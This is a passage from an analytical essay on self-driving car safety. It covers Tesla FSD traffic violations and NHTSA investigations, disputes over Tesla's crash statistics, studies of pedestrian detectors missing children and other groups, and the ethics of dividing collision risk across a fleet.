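A car that drives like the people around it is also easier for them to predict. The driver behind may expect the car to roll through a stop, and may run into it if it stops fully. Tesla makes a similar argument about speed in *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its request for exemptions from European rules on driver assistance. *Article 39* describes FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving, and Tesla wants permission for the car to exceed the speed limit when the surrounding traffic does.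 Tesla examined 708 randomly selected European samples in which FSD exceeded the detected limit. It found that in 98 percent of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic.

This argument is reasonable on a highway, where a much slower car forces others to brake or overtake. It is much weaker near a school. If most drivers ignore the lower limit there, a car that matches their speed is predictable to them but still too fast for a child who steps into the road. The median also becomes less informative as the fleet grows, because more of the surrounding cars run the same software.

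In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and counts four incidents, none of them a crash. The evidence is thin, since the petitioner supplied only three videos. The agency has not yet opened a defect investigation. It has until about January 21, 2027, to decide on the petition, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

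When a car learns to drive by imitating people, someone also has to decide which human habits to keep. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla’s self-driving AI won’t ride in it* (2026) reports that former Tesla employees who labeled training videos told Reuters that engineers and managers treated speeding as a low-priority problem. If so, Tesla partly chose to let its cars speed, though less explicitly than it chose the rolling stop, which had its own setting and a list of conditions. *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reports that Tesla has since promised that its cars in Europe will exceed the limit by no more than 10 percent.

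Cars can also fail to stop when nobody chose that behavior. In February 2023, a year after the rolling-stop recall, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the FSD test version. Fortune (2023) lists failing to stop completely among the reasons, along with driving straight from turn-only lanes and not always following speed limits. Tesla had already disabled the rolling-stop function, so the incomplete stops presumably had another cause.

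### Red lights and wrong lanes

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The agency had 58 incident reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

The reports mostly describe two kinds of violation. In the first, the car enters an intersection against a red light. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stop fully or to stay stopped, or that misread the signal. It also had six reports of cars that entered on red and then crashed, and four of those crashes caused injuries. In at least some of these incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven off while the light was still red.

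In the second category, the car enters a lane meant for oncoming traffic, crosses a double yellow line or tries to turn into a road the wrong way. NHTSA had 18 complaints, two crash-order reports and two media reports of such incidents. In a smaller group of cases, cars drove straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some incidents fall into more than one category.

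Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA learned this while working with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. If 25 red-light incidents were spread at random over 100,000 intersections, the chance that any two would happen at the same one is about 0.3 percent. Real incidents are less evenly spread, because Teslas are more common in some places and police may look harder where they have already found a problem. Even so, something at Joppa probably caused the software to make errors in more than one car. The cause could have been the position of the lights, the layout of the lanes or an error in the map, but NHTSA did not identify it. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

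A taxi company can see that two of its cars have failed in the same place. Two private owners probably don't know each other, and each may blame bad luck. Only someone who collects the reports can find the pattern, and Tesla is in the best position to do that.

By December 3, complaints had risen from 44 to 62, and NHTSA also had 14 reports filed under its crash-reporting order and four media reports (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025)). Publicity may explain part of the rise. The agency also extended the alleged defect to railroad crossings and asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with FSD engaged each month, which is needed to calculate a rate from the reports.

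The investigation was still a preliminary evaluation in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). In October, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the investigation without reporting an upgrade or a closure.

A separate investigation, into how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust, has gone further. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which is often the last stage before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that it covers 3,203,754 cars and nine incidents, including the death of a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect that its cameras' view was poor, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the impact. Tesla later improved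 the detection, but according to further analysis, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

### What a supervising driver can correct

Fifty-eight reports from 2.9 million cars is one for every 50,000 cars, but this doesn't measure how often FSD makes mistakes. If a car starts to move at a red light and the supervising owner brakes, there is usually no crash and probably no complaint, so the error stays out of the public statistics.

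Driver supervision also makes the outcomes less alike. If the shared rule fails in all 240 encounters of the background example, but each driver independently misses one error in ten, about 24 encounters go wrong.

This only works if drivers have time to act. A driver at a red light can brake when the car creeps forward. But if a car traveling at 40 miles per hour suddenly moves into the opposing lane, it covers 88 feet in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to react, and an oncoming car at the same speed covers another 88. Even attentive drivers may be too late, so the number of failures moves back toward 240. NHTSA's investigation therefore focuses on whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that drivers cannot supervise it. The agency asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

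Drivers also tend to share a weakness. Someone who has to correct the car every ten miles has good reason to watch it. Someone who has driven 5,000 miles without a correction has learned from experience that watching is unnecessary. Researchers call this automation complacency. Its effect on safety follows from a simple formula:

harmful errors = software errors × share that drivers miss

A lower software error rate is not enough to establish that the car and driver together are safer, because drivers may pay less attention as the software improves. In an invented example, the software makes 1,000 dangerous errors and drivers miss 1 percent of them, so ten cause harm. If Tesla cuts the errors to 100 but drivers relax and miss 10 percent, ten still cause harm. If drivers miss 20 percent, twenty do, twice as many as before. A large improvement in the software could still easily outweigh the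 loss of attention.

Autopilot is the best-documented case of this weakness. NHTSA examined roughly 1,000 crashes and found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot because the system's controls might not prevent misuse. By January 2026, 98.8 percent of the cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

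Nearly all the recalled cars got the update, but that is little evidence that drivers paid more attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. One concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency knew of at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When it tested cars with the driver camera covered, it found that the warnings began at the same point before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

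The camera test is stronger evidence than the crash count, because 20 crashes could still be an improvement if the cars drove enough miles. It is unclear whether NHTSA has closed the inquiry, which Money Talks News left off its April 2026 list of five open federal investigations of Tesla. An update can directly correct the decision rule in two million cars, unlike the habits of two million drivers.

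Tesla's own data are more favorable to FSD. Of 513 million lane changes in North America, only 2.5 percent came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver-monitoring system, and 0.6 percent within seven seconds after a prompt to look at the road. Tesla takes this as a sign that drivers are highly attentive. These percentages still amount to about 12.8 million lane changes shortly after a warning and 3.1 million shortly after a prompt to look at the road.

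The figures also count drivers as attentive unless the monitoring system detects inattention, and a person can face the road while thinking about something else. To find out whether attention falls as the software improves, researchers would have to follow the same drivers for months and measure how quickly they take over when something goes wrong. An average over all drivers can hide a decline among the most experienced ones.

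One of the exemptions Tesla wants in Europe would weaken supervision as a safeguard. The car could start a lane change by itself even if the system had detected an inattentive driver or was already issuing warnings. Tesla cites its low collision rates during lane changes to support the request. But if nobody is watching, the lane change depends on the software alone, as it does in a robotaxi.

### Tesla's safety figures

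Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, according to Electrek. This would make FSD eight times as safe as the average driver. The FSD figure comes from 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles (Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*).

The main objection is that Tesla compared different kinds of crashes. For its own cars, it counted crashes in which the airbags deployed. For the national average, it used federal data on crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, a much broader category. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) points out that Tesla could have used federal data on airbag deployments instead. The letter, which Senator Richard Blumenthal also signed, draws on a Reuters investigation that found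 the advantage inflated about threefold, as Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports. Dividing the claimed factor of eight by three leaves FSD about 2.7 times as safe as the average driver. That figure doesn't account for the average American car being older than a Tesla and having fewer safety features.

Tesla replies that, of the federal sources it considered, the towing data came closest to its own definition of a major collision. It regards the comparison with manually driven Teslas as the most direct. The advantage there is smaller, but cars with FSD engaged still had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

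This comparison avoids the mismatch in crash types and much of the difference in vehicle age. But Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how difficult the situations were. Owners decide when to use FSD, so if they switch it off in heavy snow or a confusing construction zone, those harder miles count as manual driving. Tesla also cautions that the results are associations, not estimates of what FSD causes.

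Tesla counts a crash toward FSD if the system was active within the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. Suppose FSD and manual driving each cause 100 crashes over the same distance, and ten of the FSD crashes happen more than five seconds after the driver takes over. Tesla's method would count 90 crashes for FSD and 110 for manual driving, so FSD would appear 18 percent safer when there is no difference. Ten is probably too many, since most dangerous situations end within five seconds, but each such crash lowers the count for FSD and raises the count for manual driving.

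Some crashes may be missing from the data. A severe impact can destroy the equipment that reports it, and in the low-visibility investigation NHTSA thought that limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman calls the company's safety report "marketing puffery". That seems too harsh for the comparison between Teslas, because the company explains the limits of that comparison in some detail, but it is fair for the claim about the average driver.

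Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and the driver together. In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to make unsupervised driving safe, according to Electrek. Owners had supervised nearly all the miles Tesla had collected. The number of times they had to intervene would be a better guide to how the cars would perform without a driver than the number of crashes, provided someone separated the necessary interventions from those made out of impatience.

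## Pedestrian detection: when errors fall on the same groups of people

Tesla's and Waymo's safety figures are averages, which can hide harm to a small group. Software that has trouble detecting certain kinds of people could cause such harm.

Suppose a fleet's software misses 1 percent of pedestrians, at random. If someone crosses in front of 1,000 of its cars, about 10 will miss that person, and for nearly everyone who crosses that often, the number will be between 4 and 17. Now suppose the misses always fall on the same 1 percent of people. The average miss rate is still 1 percent, but every car misses those people every time and detects everyone else.

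Real detectors lie somewhere in between. Suppose the software misses one person in every 100 half of the time, and the other 99 only 0.5 percent of the time. The average is still about 1 percent, but half of all misses involve the small group, so if one car has just missed someone, the next car has about a 25 percent chance of missing the same person. With random misses, that chance would be 1 percent. Some philosophers object to such repeated exclusion in itself, but it is also physically dangerous for people in this group who have to cross the same street every day.

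Human drivers also overlook some people more than others, such as those in dark clothes at night, but a person one driver overlooks has a better chance of being seen by the next.

### How a detector misses someone

A detector draws boxes around the objects in a camera image and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards boxes that score below a cutoff. In a test, a person counts as found if a remaining box overlaps enough with the box a human annotator drew. The overlap must usually be at least 50 percent of the total area the two boxes cover. The miss rate is the share of people not found.

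The cutoff strongly affects how many pedestrians a detector misses. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of the general-purpose detector YOLOv12 on European street images. The detector missed 6 percent of pedestrians with no cutoff and 62 percent with a cutoff of 0.75. With a low cutoff, a detector finds more people but also keeps more boxes around things that aren't people, and a car may brake for them.

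Training data affect who gets a low score. Training adjusts the detector to reduce its total error over all the examples, so a group with few examples has little influence on the result. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly for face detection, a related task. Performance was notably lower for Black people's faces, and leaving Black people out of the training images widened the differences between groups more than leaving out any other ethnic group did.

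Light and size also affect detection. In the dark, a person stands out less from the background and the image contains more noise. A small or distant person covers fewer pixels, which gives the detector less information.

### Skin tone: a gap that depends on the measure

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, compared how well object detectors find people with lighter and darker skin. They used BDD100K, a collection of street images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and grouped the pedestrians by the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to predict how easily skin burns. Because annotators often disagreed about small figures, the researchers kept only people whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test set.

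Eight models were scored by average precision, which rises when a detector finds people and falls when it gives false alarms. When a detector's box had to overlap the annotator's by 75 percent, the average score was 67.1 percent for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 percent for darker-skinned people. At 50 percent overlap, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4 percent. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well, but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. For a car, this is a much smaller problem than missing people entirely, though a badly placed box can make it harder to judge where a person is.

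The gap at 75 percent overlap remained when the researchers excluded people who were partly hidden. When they split one model's results by time of day, its score at night was higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people. The researchers calculate that with 100 people, one model's score can be measured only to within 17 points, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They point out that the gap appeared across models and in the larger training set. However, all eight models were tested on the same 487 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate tests would be.

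### Children

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street photographs. Annotators had labeled 16,070 people by sex, 20,115 by age and 3,513 by skin tone. On average, the detectors missed children 20 percentage points more often than adults, whereas the difference between women and men was about one point.

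The table gives results for four of the eight detectors. The adult miss rates are based on a random 80 percent of the adults. The last column is a rough calculation from the number of labeled children and adults. Children made up 2.9 percent of the people labeled by age.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Children as a share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 26% | 13% |
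| YOLOX | 13% | 42% | 9% |
| MGAN | 33% | 47% | 4% |
| PRNet | 44% | 61% | 4% |

The better detectors miss fewer children, but their miss rate for children is higher relative to their miss rate for adults. PRNet misses children 1.4 times as often as adults, and Faster R-CNN misses them five times as often. A company that switched from PRNet to Faster R-CNN would make both groups safer, but an engineer who then looked only at the overall miss rate would have little reason to suspect a problem with children.

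Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size, since both children and undetected pedestrians tend to have smaller bounding boxes. To check whether the small number of children (591) distorted the result, they repeated the comparison with as few as 20 percent of the adults, and the gap remained. This check concerns only the test images, so it doesn't show how much the gap would shrink if the detectors were trained on more images of children.

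The gap widened from 22 percentage points by day to 25 at night. In an earlier version of the study, the miss rate was about 20 percent for both men and women by day, but 37 percent for men and 40 percent for women at night. Rain raised miss rates for everyone but barely changed the gaps between groups.

The result on skin tone changed between versions. The earlier version reported a gap of 7.5 points, almost all of it from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which each missed 39 percent of darker-skinned pedestrians. In the later version, the average gap is 0.44 points, and in dry weather both detectors miss less than 4 percent of darker-skinned pedestrians. This is consistent with the small difference that Wilson and colleagues found at 50 percent overlap, the same threshold Li and colleagues used. But it doesn't independently confirm that finding, because both studies rely on the same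 skin-tone labels.

### Newer studies

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large collection of web images, reports that the detector YOLO11 found people at nearly the same rate in every demographic group, between 82 and 83 percent on average. Small differences by sex and ethnicity in one photo collection were reversed in another. These were not driving images, so the result is weak evidence about detecting distant pedestrians on a dark road, but it is a reason to doubt that every detector has a large detection gap by skin tone or sex.

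Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked at posture instead, in a much larger sample of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a cutoff of 0.25, their eight detectors' miss rate was about 7 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride, and 6 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. Hiding a leg joint or hip raised the miss rate by 21 points on average, compared with 12 for the arms and shoulders and 5 for the head.

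These errors are systematic, but most of them don't affect the same people for life, since everyone who crosses a street is sometimes side-on to a car. They can still combine with a lasting disadvantage. For example, a parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a child.

None of these newer studies repeats the comparison of children and adults, so the largest gap in the literature rests mainly on older detectors.

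### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Researchers know less about detection errors for people with mobility aids. The main driving datasets, including Waymo's public one, do not separate these pedestrians from others (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026, *PMMA*). A detector can still learn from any wheelchair users who appear in the images, but without labels, nobody can calculate how often it misses them. One of the larger specialized datasets has more than 17,000 images, but all of them come from hospitals and other indoor settings, according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025).

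Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers using wheelchairs, walkers and canes outdoors, and trained seven detectors on the images. The best detector overall reached an average precision of 89 percent for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 66 percent for pedestrians without aids and 16 percent for cane users. Wheelchairs are evidently not hard to detect once the training data contain enough of them.

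That conclusion needs some caution because the volunteers were graduate students in a parking lot, the camera stood on a four-meter pole, and the collection contains only three wheelchairs. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) points out that wheelchairs vary in frame and propulsion, and that bags or the occupant can hide their outline. The paper's models identified the type of wheelchair well in clear images from a new collection, but less well in strongly blurred ones.

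The detectors scored low on cane users mostly because they confused them with pedestrians without a cane, which is less serious than missing them. A car that makes this mistake still detects a person, but it may misjudge how fast the person will move. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (Aly and ElAarag, 2026) uses walking speeds of 4 feet per second for an average adult and 2.8 for an elderly one. At those speeds, the average adult crosses a 12-foot lane in 3 seconds and the elderly one in 4.3. Software that assumes the average speed for everyone will therefore predict that an elderly pedestrian leaves the lane 1.3 seconds earlier than they do. The Cruise car in San Francisco also accelerated because it predicted that a pedestrian would be gone when it arrived.

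### From a missed box to a collision

Most of these studies test detectors on single images, but a car's cameras take many images a second. Tracking software can keep following a person through a few images in which the detector misses them. Aly and ElAarag designed a traffic signal that uses such tracking and gives slow pedestrians more time. Their detector misses 26 percent of children, elderly people and people with disabilities in any one image, but the system can handle ten misses in a row, or a third of a second.

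Their simulation treats each miss as independent of the one before, but consecutive images are nearly identical. If misses were independent, a 26 percent miss rate would hardly matter, because ten consecutive misses would happen about once in 700,000 sequences. But if the detector misses a man because of the shape of his wheelchair, it is likely to miss him again a thirtieth of a second later, because the shape is the same. Tracking also can't help until the detector has found him.

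Other sensors can detect people the camera misses. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, and radar measures how fast an object is approaching. How much these sensors help depends on whether they fail in the same situations as the camera. If camera and lidar each miss 1 percent of people independently, both miss one person in 10,000. But a parked van that hides a child from the camera also hides the child from a lidar mounted next to it. If both sensors miss the same 20 percent of such children, adding the second sensor does not reduce the number missed.

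A car can detect a pedestrian and still be too close to stop. Suppose the software recognizes people once they reach a certain height in the image, so that it detects a six-foot adult at 180 feet but a four-foot child only at 120 feet. A car traveling at 45 miles per hour that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard needs about 130 feet to stop. It stops in time for the adult but hits the child at about 14 miles per hour. At 30 miles per hour, it needs only 65 feet and stops for both, so whether the later detection leads to a collision depends on the car's speed.

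### What applies to commercial cars

The miss rates in these studies do not apply to robotaxis. The researchers tested open models, most of them on single camera images without lidar, radar or a map. Companies can train on far more driving data, and a car that missed 5 percent of adults outright could not operate for long in a city.

The causes probably also affect companies' own detectors, since children appear small in any camera's images and unusual wheelchairs are rare in any company's data. However, the size of the gaps in open detectors can't be assumed to be the same in companies' detectors. For skin tone, it is uncertain whether a gap exists at all, because the results for open detectors depend on the measure and the images.

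None of these studies reports miss rates by group for a commercial system. Waymo's crash figures, as El Español reported them, don't count children or wheelchair users separately, but the total for pedestrians limits how badly any one group can fare. If human drivers have 100 injury crashes with pedestrians, Waymo's claimed 93 percent reduction would leave seven over the same distance. Even if all seven involved children, children would be safer than with human drivers, provided that more than seven of the original 100 crashes involved children.

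The figure is much less reassuring for small groups. Aly and ElAarag, using US Census data, put wheelchair users at 1.6 percent of the population. If wheelchair users had been involved in 1.6 of the 100 crashes and were now involved in all seven that remain, their risk would have more than quadrupled. This is the most extreme case possible, and there is no evidence that it has happened, but a total for all pedestrians can't rule it out.

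### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to report results by group. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians in general and 2 percent of wheelchair users. A test needs about 1,000 wheelchair users to detect this difference reliably, and a random sample with that many would include more than 60,000 pedestrians. A large fleet encounters that many people quickly, so labeling them takes the most effort. Li and colleagues left out disability and exact age because annotators can't judge them consistently from car camera images. Companies would also have to store sensitive information about people who never agreed to take part, though using paid volunteers could avoid some of this problem.

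Developers can also add examples of a group to the training data or give the existing ones more weight. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of darker-skinned pedestrians, the score for that group at 75 percent overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3, but the score for lighter-skinned pedestrians also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4, so most of the gap remained. Targeted training can also narrow one gap while widening another. After Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained YOLOv12 further on street images of pedestrians, the gap for people with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points at the strictest cutoff, while the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5. People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so a developer who checked only the first gap would have missed a more dangerous change and sent it to every car in an update.

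Lowering the confidence cutoff requires no extra data or hardware. In the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, it reduced miss rates and most of the gaps between groups. It also causes more false alarms, and hard braking for a shadow can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision, so choosing a cutoff also means deciding how to divide the risk between pedestrians and people in vehicles.

For darkness, developers can add infrared or thermal cameras, which register heat and need no visible light, but every car then needs extra hardware. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) describes a cheaper use of infrared. An infrared camera records the same scenes as an ordinary one, and software uses its images to label the people in the ordinary images. Detectors trained on these labels perform about as well as those trained on human labels, and the finished car needs only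 the ordinary camera. Such a detector still can't detect a person who leaves no trace in the visible image. To find the light level at which this happens, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, darken images artificially in small steps, add the noise that a real sensor would produce, and measure how detection changes. With labels for age or skin tone, the same method could show how dark it has to be before a detector starts to miss people in each group.

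## Sharing out risk on the road: small moral choices repeated across a fleet

Even software that detected everyone equally well would have to divide risk among the people around the car. Public debate about this has mostly concerned cars that can't avoid killing someone. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016) asked people to imagine pedestrians suddenly appearing in front of a driverless car, which can drive on and kill them or swerve and kill its own passenger. The scenario adapts the trolley problem, in which the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five workers onto a track where it will kill one. Participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but preferred to ride in cars that always protect their passengers themselves. Moral Machine, a website run by MIT, later collected almost 40 million judgments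 on similar dilemmas, according to Krügel's dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024).

### A dilemma that almost never occurs

Critics object that real cars will hardly ever face this choice. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) summarizes an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks that a car slow enough to choose between victims can probably avoid hitting either, while a car too fast to avoid a crash probably lacks the control to choose. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because tire grip and the car's information are limited. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) points out that driving software makes a long sequence of decisions based on probabilities rather than one choice with known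 outcomes.

Such choices do occasionally arise. Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* describes a bus driver on a South African mountain pass who swerved to avoid two cyclists at a sharp corner in March 2015. The bus overturned, killing three passengers. If a choice like this came up once in a billion miles, the million-car fleet from the background section would face it 12 times a year. But the same fleet would have about 8,000 injury crashes a year even at Waymo's claimed rate of 0.67 per million miles, so the critics are right that ordinary driving deserves more attention.

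Keeling defends the dilemmas on other grounds. He thinks a simplified case can reveal which considerations matter morally, just as physicists learn about real gases by studying an ideal gas that doesn't exist. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd, and a car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to do this, but Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake instead. If he is right, software that only adds up expected deaths leaves out something that matters morally.

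### Ten billion passes

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, reply to the critics that ordinary driving also divides risk. A car that passes closer to a cyclist stays farther from oncoming traffic, which puts the cyclist in slightly more danger and the car's occupant in slightly less. The difference is too small to notice in a single pass, but across a fleet it shows up in the number of deaths. They call this a statistical trolley dilemma. A bull bar, the rigid frame on the front of some vehicles, also shifts risk, because it protects the vehicle but makes a crash worse for a pedestrian.

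Suppose a fleet passes cyclists 10 billion times a year (all numbers here are invented). The cyclist's risk of death is 1.0 per 100 million passes and the occupant's is 0.5, so 100 cyclists and 50 occupants die each year. An update then moves the cars slightly closer to the cyclist. This raises the cyclist's risk to 1.2, an increase of only 1 in 500 million per pass, and lowers the occupant's to 0.4. Across the fleet, 120 cyclists and 40 occupants now die each year.

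Total deaths rise from 150 to 160, so a company that counted every death equally would reject the update. Let w be the weight a company gives to an occupant's death when a cyclist's death counts as 1. The new position is better by that measure if

120 + 40w < 100 + 50w, or equivalently w > 2.

A company that knows the risks and still chooses the new position therefore values an occupant's life at more than twice a cyclist's, even if nobody wrote down a weight. A company could also choose that position without knowing the risks, for example because passengers complain about driving close to oncoming trucks and the company rarely hears from cyclists.

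Death counts would be slow to reveal the change. Even if the risk stayed the same, cyclist deaths would rise by 20 or more from one year to the next about one time in 12, just by chance. Detecting the change reliably would take more than four years of driving in each position. Near misses and measured passing distances would reveal it sooner.

The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the other lane is clear, but then the company has to weigh lives against time. If waiting added five seconds to each pass and prevented half of the original 150 deaths, the fleet would wait an extra 13.9 million hours a year to save 75 lives, or about 21 years per life. Many people would accept that trade-off. But prolonged hesitation behind another vehicle can itself become unsafe as the traffic changes, according to *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday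 Scenarios* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts.

The total number of deaths also leaves out differences between the two groups. According to *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), the amount of risk a road user is exposed to should take into account how vulnerable they are, whether they took the risk voluntarily and whether they consented to it. The occupant chose the ride and benefits from it, while the cyclist has no say in the car's position and no bodywork to protect them.

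The risk is uneven among cyclists too. For a cyclist the fleet passes 500 times a year, the yearly risk of death rises from 5 to 6 in a million. For a courier it passes 20,000 times a year, the risk rises from 200 to about 240 in a million.

### Where people would put the car

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, let people in Germany choose a self-driving car's position in its lane. Each participant saw one of 29 drawings of the car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. The chance of a collision was very small, lowest in the middle, and grew faster the closer the car came to either side. Participants had to assume that a collision would kill everyone involved. The number of people in the other cars varied from one to five, and the road user on the right was either a car or a cyclist. Some participants had to imagine themselves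 inside the self-driving car, while for others it was empty.

The middle position minimizes collisions but not necessarily deaths. Suppose that for every million trips in the middle, the empty self-driving car has one collision with a car carrying five people on its left and one with a car carrying one person on its right, and that each collision kills everyone in the other car. Moving slightly to the right might change the number of collisions to 0.8 on the left and 1.3 on the right. Total collisions would rise from 2 to 2.1, but deaths would fall from 6 to 5.3.

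Participants made such trades. When both of the other cars held one person, they left the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one car held more people, they placed the self-driving car closer to the other, by about two of the 99 steps for each additional passenger. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person, but this difference could be due to chance. It can't reflect the cyclist's greater vulnerability, since every collision in the experiment was fatal. Krügel and Uhl suggest that extra room for cyclists could be justified because cyclists endanger other people less.

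Participants who imagined themselves in the car chose much the same positions, although leaving the middle increased their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 people from the main study, 92 percent correctly identified the middle as the place with the lowest collision risk for the car. The participants' choices were more altruistic than the 2016 surveys would suggest. People may be more willing to accept a tiny extra risk for others than certain death, but the drawing was also hypothetical, so participants took no real risk by being generous.

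The sample may also not represent the public well. In an earlier version of the study, Krügel and Uhl (2022) report that only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants answered two control questions correctly and could complete the survey. Among those who positioned an empty car, people who also solved a well-known reasoning puzzle left more room for the fuller car. The people excluded by the control questions also use the roads, and this result suggests they might have cared less about passenger numbers.

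The main result also holds outside Germany. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reports very similar preferences among almost 11,000 participants in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimize the probability of an accident.

Engineers can build such trades into a car's planning software. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios and defined risk as the expected severity of a collision. They compared software that minimized only the risk to its own car with software that minimized the average of that risk and the risk to other road users. Minimizing the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent but lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. Minimizing only the others' risk gave the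 worst overall result, because the car put itself in so much danger.

The simulated road users did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain they were about its movements, so the percentages may differ on real streets. A plain average also gives the car's risk and the others' risk equal weight, which is a moral choice.

### One choice or a hundred

Each participant in the German experiment judged a single traffic situation, but a company decides billions of them at once. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in an essay published by the London School of Economics that this difference can change which decision seems right.

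Thoma's example is an automated rescue center that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and a 50 percent chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but she sees nothing immoral or irrational in choosing the first to make sure someone survives.

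Suppose a designer must settle 100 such choices in advance, all in the same way, and the outcomes are independent. The first option saves exactly 100 people. The second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance that it saves fewer than 100 at less than 0.5 percent (it is about 0.04 percent). The cautious first option, which seemed reasonable in a single case, will therefore almost certainly save fewer people.

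Designers must therefore either treat each car as a stand-in for its user and let it be as cautious as a thoughtful person might be, or judge the combined results and have every car maximize expected value. Thoma thinks the right answer is not obvious and may depend on the context.

Her example assumes that outcomes are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet with one decision rule. If the second option relies on shared software that may or may not work, the 100 outcomes can be correlated. The variance formula from the background section gives the spread of results for different levels of correlation. In the two middle rows, the last column uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated outcomes.

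| Correlation r | Standard deviation in lives saved (mean 150) | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 21 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 17% |
| 1 | 150 | 50% |

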